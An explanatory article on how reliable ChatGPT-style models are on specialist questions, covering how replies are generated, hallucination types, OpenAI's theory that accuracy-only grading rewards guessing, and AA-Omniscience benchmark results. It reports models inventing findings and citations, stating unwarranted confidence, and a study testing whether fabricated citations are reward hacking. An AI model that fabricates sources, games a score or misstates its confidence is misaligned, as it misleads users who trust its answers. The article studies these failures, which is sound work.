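# The reliability of ChatGPT-style systems on in-depth technical questions

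## How a chat model answers, and the ways its answer can fail

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. People ask them questions they would once have taken to a doctor, lawyer, engineer or library, and get a fluent answer in seconds. The answer is often right, but wrong answers tend to read just as well, so the reader needs another way to tell whether an answer is correct.

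Sam Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes a small case. In April 2026 Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a research paper, and the summary contained the claim that the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth had written that paper, with Kirsten Jack, and published it in 2018. It was a qualitative study: two community groups, in Manchester and Bristol, wrote poems about environmental change, and the researchers analysed the poems for what the participants knew and thought. Nobody measured memory, and there is no 27% anywhere in the paper. (The summary also gave the year as 2019.)

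Illingworth caught this error only because the paper was familiar. Nothing in the summary would have revealed it to someone who didn't know the paper, and an exact figure makes a sentence feel checked. One anecdote doesn't show how often such errors happen, but the way a model produces a reply helps explain how they can.

### How a reply is made

Before a chat model can answer questions, a developer trains it on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that make it up) until it predicts well which word comes next. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model sees only examples of fluent language. The model learns facts as a side effect. If thousands of pages give the boiling point of water, the model needs the right number to predict the text well, and that number ends up stored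 somehow in the parameters. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a user tutorial from Claude's developer, Anthropic, calls this store parametric memory.

A model with only this training continues text but does not reliably converse, so the developer trains it further. For the first ChatGPT, human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate these conversations (OpenAI, 2022). Trainers then ranked several replies to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, which scores replies automatically, and trained the chat model to produce replies that score well. Developers have since added other automatic ratings, such as whether a program passes its tests. Human rankings reflect what trainers prefer, however, and a trainer who does not know the right answer may rank a wrong one above it. OpenAI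 acknowledged that its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

A chat model answers each message from its context, which is all the text available to it for that reply. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows*, the context holds the application's standing instructions, any documents or search results, all earlier messages and replies, and the new message at the end. The application sends all of this again for each reply. The model has no other record of the conversation, so if its second reply contained a false statement, that statement is part of the text it uses to produce its fifth, along with the user's messages.

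Current Claude models can take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), which Anthropic compares to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Anthropic warns in its documentation that accuracy and recall get worse as the context grows. When a conversation approaches the limit, the application can have the model summarise it and replace the original messages with the summary. If the summary drops a detail, such as an allergy the user mentioned early on, the model no longer has that detail when it answers.

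The system then generates the reply one token at a time. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one (usually with some randomness), adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Nothing in this loop checks whether the text is true. Once a summary reaches "poetry boosts memory by", a percentage is a very likely continuation, whether or not any study supports it. This is a guess about what happened in Illingworth's case, but it shows how a precise number can appear without a source. The randomness is also one reason the same question can get different answers when asked twice.

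Two optional steps change this process considerably. Many current models write out their reasoning before the answer. They generate this reasoning token by token, as they do the answer, but it goes into the context, so the model can try a calculation, find a contradiction and start again. Models can also search the web or run code, and the results enter the context as text. How readily Claude does this depends partly on an effort setting. Anthropic explains that Claude is more likely to search and check at higher effort, and to answer directly at lower effort. In ChatGPT, search is on by default for all models, according to OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* Search helps only if the model runs it, reaches a page that holds the answer (paywalls and technical faults can prevent this) and uses that page correctly.

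### What makes a question in-depth and technical

The capital of France is an easy question. Countless texts give the answer, it doesn't depend on any conditions, and anyone can look it up. Specialist questions are harder partly because the facts they need are rare. OpenAI offers an analogy from image recognition. With enough labelled photographs, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of photographs would teach it to tell a pet's birthday, because birthdays follow no pattern. Spelling does follow patterns, and models rarely misspell. The default value of a setting in one version of a little-used software library is more like the birthday, because a model can't work it out from patterns in language and must have retained it from training.

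Specialist answers also depend on several conditions at once, such as a patient's age, kidney function and other medicines, or a contract's date and governing law. An answer that respects all but one of them can be flatly wrong. A mild version of this problem appears even in non-specialist questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chat models every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. Many answers were accurate. But where the rules differ between the four nations of the United Kingdom, several models gave a single broad answer, as if one nation's rule applied in all of them. The nation is only one condition, and a clinical or legal question may depend on half a dozen.

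Some answers are harder to check than others. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works, but someone who asks whether a clause in a lease is enforceable has only the text of the answer, and asked because they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Researchers call it overreliance when a user accepts a model's wrong answer.

### Three failures, and two errors of another kind

A model can lose or misread what the user gave it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary that says the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the article being summarized says the regulator approved it in 2019. A model can also ignore, by its fifth reply, a condition the user set in the first message, a failure that experiments with simulated conversations test for. Or it can take a request in a sense the user never meant.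 When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it conceded that its models usually guessed what the user intended when a question was ambiguous, though ideally they would have asked.

Making an unsupported claim is a different failure from misreading, because it can happen when there is nothing to misread. Researchers at OpenAI, including Adam Tauman Kalai, asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's PhD dissertation. It gave three different titles, all wrong. The question was clear and the context contained no misleading text, but the model didn't have the answer and made up plausible titles.

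Unsupported statements about sources are of two kinds. In a reference failure, the cited source does not exist or the model misidentifies it. In a content failure, the source exists but does not contain what the model attributes to it. The 27% was a content failure, and the wrong year was a small reference failure. Illingworth reports that invented references have almost stopped appearing in the author's own use, and that the usual problem now is the overclaim, in which the paper is real but the model presents a correlation as a cause, or a limitation the researchers raised about their own work as a key finding. Overclaims are in one way worse for the reader, because finding one requires reading the paper, whereas a quick search can show that a paper does not exist.

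The remaining failure is expressing the wrong degree of confidence, which can happen whether or not the answer is right. One way to find out how confident a model is is to ask it. When a writer for the mathematics publication Plus Magazine asked ChatGPT for the capital of France and how sure it was, it answered "Paris" with complete certainty, which was justified. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy over many answers, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. If it gives a hundred answers at 90% confidence and only sixty are right, it is overconfident.

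The first ChatGPT could also make the opposite error, denying that it knew an answer and then getting it right after a slight rewording of the question. When a model does not know, the useful reply is often an abstention, meaning "I don't know" or a refusal to guess. Models guess instead partly because of how developers train and grade them. In ordinary use, readers see no percentage showing how confident the model is, so they go by tone, which is a poor guide. OpenAI writes on its help page, "Confidence isn't reliability." A user who is warned that a dissertation title may be wrong can look it up, but without the warning the user may copy the error into a bibliography.

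The research literature calls much of this hallucination and classifies it in more than one way. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the text the model was given, from extrinsic ones, which that text neither supports nor refutes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with knowledge about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the prompt. The two sets of categories don't correspond, because a summary that adds a true fact absent from the article contains an extrinsic hallucination but not a factuality one.

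The choice of definition affects what a test measures, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out about existing benchmarks. OpenAI defines hallucinations as plausible statements that are false. A broader definition covers any plausible statement presented as fact that is false or unsupported, so even a lucky guess at a stranger's birthday counts. "Hallucination rate" also has more than one meaning. In one test it is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, and in another it is the share of unsupported claims among all the claims checked, so the two figures are not comparable.

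In an error of reasoning, the model has the question and the facts right but draws a conclusion that does not follow from them, for instance by counting the same cost twice in a budget. Outdated knowledge was true when the developer gathered the training text but has since stopped being true. Full Fact found chat models presenting old information as current, or missing that a policy or a figure had changed. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A web search can supply this year's figure, but it does little for a model that has misread the question. The categories overlap in practice. A model that gives last year's tax threshold as today's, with no date attached, is both out of date and more confident than it should be.

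### From the 2022 warning to late 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people tried it within days. Commentators in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM pointed out that it made the same kinds of mistakes as its predecessors. In its launch announcement, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. The stage of training that used the reward scores had no source of truth to check replies against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly. Training it to imitate human writers misled it, because the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, while the sample answers reflect what the writer knows. A trainer who writes down a fact that the model never learned is in effect teaching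 it to assert things without grounds.

That warning was about a model that is now four years old, and today's models are far stronger. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) writes that coding agents (models that write and run programs largely on their own) often made mistakes until November 2025, when new models from Anthropic and OpenAI made them reliable enough for daily work. Several generations of models have followed. Even Illingworth, whose 27% came from the top model of April 2026, found much improvement by November.

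The most systematic evidence of the change comes from Queen and Zou's *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026). They retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted trend lines and counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. By that measure, 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had grown stronger. One of the expired findings dates from 2023, when Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews and found that 55% of its citations were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent a citation, though some other models still do. Models have also largely stopped missing facts in the middle of long texts and giving up correct answers when the user objects.

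The 44% figure probably does not represent all research on the subject, because developers are most likely to work on widely cited failures. An interviewee in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) said that the companies spend their time on models that respond to observed problems. An effect can also count as expired while it is still strong in some models.

Academic publishing is slow enough that findings about older models are still being published as new. Turner's (2026) commentary, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, discusses an April 2026 journal article which reported that doctoral students outperform generative AI in written assessments. The article's methods section shows that all the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Results on models from before 2025 are best treated as historical unless someone has replicated them on newer models.

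Queen and Zou found that some of the failures they retested have weakened but still occur, including hallucinations in niche domains and trouble with instructions that run over several turns. A long technical conversation involves both niche topics and instructions of this kind.

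## Theory: why models guess when they do not know

The most developed account of why chat models guess comes from Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology. They posted it as a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, in September 2025. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in Nature in April 2026.

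In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that a model that does this well will produce some false statements, even if every statement in the text is true. Later training should remove these errors, but they argue that it removes only some because developers judge models by tests on which a guess scores better than "I don't know". This claim about tests rests partly on how developers behave, and most critics have focused on it.

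The Nature version keeps the theorems, broadens the proposed remedy, and adds an experiment on four models. It also corrects a slip in the preprint, which gives the penalty for a wrong answer as 2 points in a case where the formula gives 3.

### Why a model trained on true statements produces false ones

The plausible statements on a subject, such as all the sentences that give a person's birthday, can be divided into valid statements (V) and errors (E). A pretrained model assigns a probability to each statement. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to the errors, which is how often it would produce a false statement when generating freely.

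Now consider a task that looks easier, which is to read a statement and judge whether it is valid. Kalai and colleagues set up a test in which half the statements come from the true text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, that counts as a verdict of "valid"; otherwise the verdict is "error". The share of wrong verdicts is err_iiv (for "is it valid"). The theorem links the two rates:

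$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The fraction |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for each right one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the probability threshold and the share of real text that does. When both corrections are small, a model that misjudges 10% of the test statements must produce errors at least about 20% of the time.

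The proof treats the two kinds of wrong verdict separately. In the first, the model rates a false statement above the threshold. Errors make up half the test in equal shares, so this statement accounts for 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. In the second, the model rates some true statements below the threshold. If the model is calibrated, a matching share of its own output must also lie below the threshold. Valid statements can fill only a little of that share, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so errors must fill the rest.

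A model that always outputs "I don't know" never errs, and neither does one that only repeats documents from an error-free training set. But pretraining rewards prediction, and neither model predicts new text well. Pretraining also tends to make δ small. If a model gave too much probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling down all their probabilities would improve its predictions, so training pushes towards that correction.

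Calibration in this sense is about how often statements occur in text, so a chat model can lose it and still state its confidence accurately. Kalai and colleagues expect a well-trained chat model to be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should decline to answer where ordinary text would contain an answer.

The theorem doesn't depend on the model's internal design or on whether it produces one word at a time. It reduces the question of why models produce falsehoods to why classifiers make mistakes, which statisticians have studied for decades. One cause of these mistakes is a model badly suited to the task. In ten trials reported in the preprint, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because models read text in chunks rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and found the single D. Better models remove errors of this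 kind, but they can't remove errors about facts that follow no pattern and are missing from the training text.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already studied such facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but a model that writes sentences like this from scratch will nearly always write false ones. They showed that a calibrated model produces such falsehoods at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. The 2025 preprint added questions and the option to abstain, which their setting lacked.

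The preprint calls this share the singleton rate. It is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples. Counting facts seen once follows a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. Likewise, the number of facts that appear once in the training text indicates how many others do not appear at all. The model goes wrong on these missing facts, though it could memorise the ones it has seen.

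Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is 20%. The theorem subtracts 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points, because a random guess is occasionally right and abstention is allowed. It subtracts about 1.5 points more for the limited size of the sample. A calibrated pretrained model will therefore give a false birthday at least 18% of the time, less any miscalibration, when the questions come up as often as they do in the text. (With only a thousand statements, the correction for sample size would be larger than the whole rate and the bound would be useless.)

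The bound is also close to the best possible. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model that memorises every birthday it has seen. For unseen birthdays, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random. Its error rate is just under the singleton rate, within sampling error.

National capitals appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is near zero and the theorem does not imply any errors. References to books and articles should be similar, since a published work usually appears in several catalogues, web pages and bibliographies. Kalai and Vempala concluded in 2023 that models had no statistical need to invent references, and suggested that limited capacity might be the cause. That fits the decline in invented citations that Queen and Zou found. By contrast,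 the default value of a setting in an obscure software library may well appear only once in the training text, or never.

### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while abstaining earns 0, so a model scores higher on average if it always guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the exception, WildBench, a model grades replies on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an abstention might get 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply containing factual errors gets 5 or 6.

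A test can affect a model without being part of its training. Developers look at scores when they choose data and methods and when they decide which version to release, so versions that guess have an advantage. Web search doesn't remove that advantage, because guessing still raises the score whenever the search finds nothing.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. Ranking the two by accuracy alone puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors.

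The remedy is to charge for wrong answers, and the right charge follows from a short calculation. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost L points. A model that is right with probability p expects p − (1 − p)L from answering. This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L, which gives

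$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. For a model with 60% confidence in its answer, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 for answering and 0 for abstaining, so it should abstain. Under ordinary grading, the same answer would have an expected score of +0.6.

| Confidence required (t) | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering when 60% sure | Better choice |
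|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model scores best by answering only when it is more than 75% sure.

### Open rubrics

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have used them, and so does AA-Omniscience, a test of chat models. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. They want this done in the mainstream tests that developers already compete on, since specialised hallucination tests get little attention.

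Stating the penalty for wrong answers matters because a hidden penalty favors models whose usual rate of guessing happens to suit it. If the question states the penalty, one model can do well at every setting by guessing when there is no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high. GPT-5-mini did adjust in this way. When told that only correct answers counted, it almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%.

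For the Nature version, the researchers tested whether open rubrics would make a hallucination remedy more attractive to developers. They ran SimpleQA on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With the remedy, each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Under ordinary grading with no stated rubric, this cut errors but lowered accuracy for all four models (GPT-5 fell from 49% to 42%), so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the remedy raised every model's score, including GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

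It also raised scores slightly when the stated penalty was zero, but in that case the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. That small gain therefore doesn't show that abstaining no longer conflicted with accuracy. The researchers also didn't train any model on open rubrics, though others have trained models to abstain. They did show that the scoring would no longer count against a developer who adopted the remedy.

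The results at higher penalties are less encouraging. All four models were told the penalty, yet without the remedy they all scored below zero when a wrong answer lost them 3 or 9 points. Each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. Stating the penalty is of limited use when a model overestimates its chance of being right.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that no language model can avoid hallucinating. They define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and the correct output, and treat the correct outputs as a function that a computer could calculate. They use a standard argument from the theory of computation to show that every model gets at least one such function wrong.

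The preprint from OpenAI gives a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system that uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator to answer whatever they cover, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else, will never hallucinate. On this view, only pretrained models that match the statistics of text must produce falsehoods, and later training can teach a model to abstain. Kalai and Vempala had likewise warned against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

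Both sides can be right because they define "hallucination" differently. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, a model that answers "I don't know" when a correct answer exists is still hallucinating, because its output doesn't match that answer. For someone asking about a drug dose, though, "I don't know" is very different from a wrong number.

The counterexample is also too limited to be a useful chat model, since it can only look things up and do arithmetic. The preprint cites theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and by Kalavasis and colleagues, showing that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model can therefore avoid falsehoods by giving up some breadth, but how much a useful chat model would have to give up remains an open question. *On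 the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes the intermediate position that basic limits guarantee some hallucination and grading adds to it.

### Can a model tell what it does not know?

Abstention helps only if a model can tell when to abstain. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that it cannot. A transformer (the type of network behind current chat models) always computes a next token, they say, and has no internal way to withhold an answer. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, not whether a statement is true, and "I don't know" is one more pattern it reproduces. They conclude that only an outside check can stop hallucination. They built one that compares claims with a structured store of facts, and report that it blocked every false answer in their tests. Such a check works only for claims that the store covers.

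"I don't know" is just another string of tokens, but whether a model produces it can still depend on what the model has stored, and the SimpleQA figures suggest that it does. When GPT-5-mini was free to abstain, about 43% of its answers were right. When the instructions pushed it to guess, it answered roughly another 62% of all the questions but got only about another 6% of the total right. So it was right on perhaps one in ten of the questions it had first declined. A model with no usable signal about its own knowledge would have done about equally well on the questions it chose to answer and the ones it first declined.

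In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's interpretability researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, handles questions about people, and found part of a mechanism behind such guessing. They identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features leads to a refusal and is active by default when a user asks a question. Another group becomes active when the model recognises a name, and suppresses the refusal.

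When researchers asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, it recognised the name and answered basketball. It declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers had made up. They then switched on the network's "known name" features for Batkin, and the model replied that he plays chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the model's internal state changed its answer.

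The same mechanism can fail without any intervention when a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact in question. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal. If other models work similarly, the risk of a wrong answer is greatest on partly familiar subjects, and specialists' questions often combine a well-known drug or statute with a little-known detail. However, the researchers studied one model on a small number of prompts, and their method captures only part of its computation.

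### Is the grading to blame?

A model's ability to abstain doesn't show that grading is why it so often guesses instead. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested a version of the incentive explanation on citations. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Naboulsi put 900 questions in law, science and medicine to each of twelve snapshots of open models from 2024, which their developers had published from each stage of training. Some questions concerned famous works, some concerned real but obscure ones, and some had no correct citation. Naboulsi registered the predictions before running the models.

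Training after the pretraining stage raised fabrication steeply. On questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one bad citation rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Across all questions, asking for citations raised the share from 34% to 74% in the further-trained models but lowered it from 9% to under 1% in the pretrained ones. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources had a much weaker effect, so length alone doesn't explain the rise. The figures for pretrained models are low partly because these models seldom cite anything.

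But Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply for obscure works, where the incentive to invent a reference is strongest, and it did not. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, since a model that simply follows the instruction to give citations would produce much the same results. Most of the increase also came at the first step after pretraining, when models learn to imitate sample answers, and fabrication levelled off in the later stages that use rewards. Rewards alone do not easily explain this pattern, but it fits OpenAI's 2022 warning that sample answers can teach a model to assert things it never learned. Settling the question would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

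Another critic, Wei Xing, accepts in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations, but argues that they would spoil the experience for users. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of SimpleQA questions, which illustrates his concern, though those questions are harder than most people's. If Xing is right, developers have a commercial reason to keep their models guessing that new scoring rules won't remove.

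In a commentary on the OpenAI blog post, Russ Abbott objects that the post confuses generating fluent language with generating valid statements. This objection does not apply to the theorem about pretraining, which assumes only that the model learns to match text and shows that falsehoods follow from this.

### Why the theory gives no error rate for real use

None of these results shows how often people get false statements from a chat model. The singleton bound applies to a pretrained model, but people use models that have had further training and often have web search. To calculate the bound, one would have to count how often each fact appears in the training text, and the result would differ for birthdays, drug interactions and software settings. The theorem also assumes that users ask about each fact as often as the text mentions it, but specialists tend to ask about facts that are rarely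 mentioned.

The mathematics also simplifies errors, counting a page of advice with one wrong date and a page that is wrong throughout as one error each. The framework does not cover misunderstandings. If someone asks about phones and means landlines, a correct answer about mobile phones counts as valid. With a penalty of t/(1 − t), a model can decide correctly when to answer only if its estimate of its own accuracy is sound. Researchers have to measure how sound that estimate is by asking particular models questions with known answers.

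## Short-answer tests: wrong answers, abstention and stated confidence

Researchers can measure how often a chat model guesses by asking it thousands of questions that each have one short answer, such as a date, a name or a number. They then count the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Some tests also ask the model how confident it is in each answer, so researchers can compare its stated confidence with its accuracy.

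### How researchers write and mark the questions

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of this kind called AA-Omniscience. According to *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a program based on a language model turns facts from authoritative sources, such as official software documentation, into questions, then revises or discards the bad ones. One draft question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Several cases did, so the program narrowed the question to a Privy Council case from 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed, because someone could know Python very well without knowing that.

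One surviving question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of 28.0 is incorrect, and "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, the question counts as not attempted. Another language model marks the answers because there are thousands for each model tested. For the original test, the researchers chose a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash because its marks agreed with human marks better than those of the other models they tried.

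The instructions before each question tell the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Few people add anything like this to their own questions, so a model may well guess more often in ordinary use than in the test.

### SimpleQA and the effect of web search

Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern for these tests in 2024 with SimpleQA, which they described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. One person wrote each question and its answer, a second person answered it independently, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers agreed. They also chose questions that at least one of OpenAI's models had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, got 38% right.

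That result is now out of date, partly because of web search. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with search got 90% of SimpleQA right. Most of the answers are on a web page, so a model that can search needs only to find the page and copy the fact. With search, the test is saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between good models.

When a model can't search, SimpleQA still measures what it has retained from training. In 2025, Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned version of 1,000 questions for this purpose. They removed near-duplicates and wrong reference answers, and balanced the topics. AA-Omniscience also allows no tools, but its questions are closer to what a professional might ask.

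### AA-Omniscience and its three scores

The original AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The researchers aimed for questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and tested them on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough.

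Let c be the number of correct answers, p the number of partially correct ones, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of abstentions. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right, c/(c + p + i + a). The net score, which the paper calls the Omniscience Index, subtracts the wrong answers:

$$\text{Net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

It runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer costs as much as a right answer earns, which puts the break-even confidence at 50%. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions the model got right:

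$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

A rate of 60% means that, of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 60% and abstained or was partially correct on the rest. It doesn't mean that 60% of all the model's answers are wrong.

In the first results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), announced in November 2025, only three models had more right answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Jackson and colleagues point out that a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead almost immediately with a score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It led because it answered more questions correctly. *Independent AI testing authority turns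 from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that it got 54% right but had a hallucination rate of 88%, which means it almost never abstained.

The leading score rose quickly after that. Claude Fable 5 reached 40 in June 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and GPT-6 Astra reached 44 on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard by September.

### Version 1.1 and the newest models

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, rewrote ambiguous or mistaken ones, and added new ones. Models scored 2 points lower on average, though the median drop was 0.6. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing scores directly across the two versions.

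The new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68%, the highest on the leaderboard at the start of November 2026, and a net score of 46. The difference between the two figures is the share of wrong answers, about 22%. Fable 5.1 therefore gave wrong answers to about 22/32, or 69%, of the questions it did not answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate.

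Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Its accuracy follows from these two numbers. If A is the share it got right, the share it got wrong is 0.11 × (1 − A), and the difference between them must be 0.54:

$$A - 0.11(1 - A) = 0.54 \quad\Rightarrow\quad A = \frac{0.65}{1.11} \approx 0.59$$

Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong. Its share of correct answers was 9 percentage points lower than Fable 5.1's, but it made about a fifth as many errors.

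The same arithmetic gives the share of wrong answers for other models. The first four rows below are from the original test and the last two are from version 1.1. Figures are rounded, and "neither" covers abstentions and partially correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 48% |
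| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 41% | 5% | 13 | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives fewer wrong answers overall than the older Claude 4.1 Opus, but its hallucination rate is much higher. The rate is calculated only over questions the model doesn't answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 answers many more questions correctly, so fewer are left, and it guesses at most of those instead of abstaining. Comparing only the hallucination rates would therefore make Anthropic's newer model look less reliable.

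A low rate can be just as misleading. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 1%. A model can reach 1% by declining to answer nearly every question it doesn't know, even if it knows very little. Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% on version 1.1 is more impressive, but Argon must have got fewer than half the questions right, since a higher accuracy would have put its net score among the top three.

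OpenAI's newest models still guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a hallucination rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol a rate of 55%. Only Claude Fable 5.2 is more accurate than Astra. If Astra gets about 68% of questions right, as Fable 5.1 did, then it gives wrong answers to about 19% of all questions (59% of the remaining 32%).

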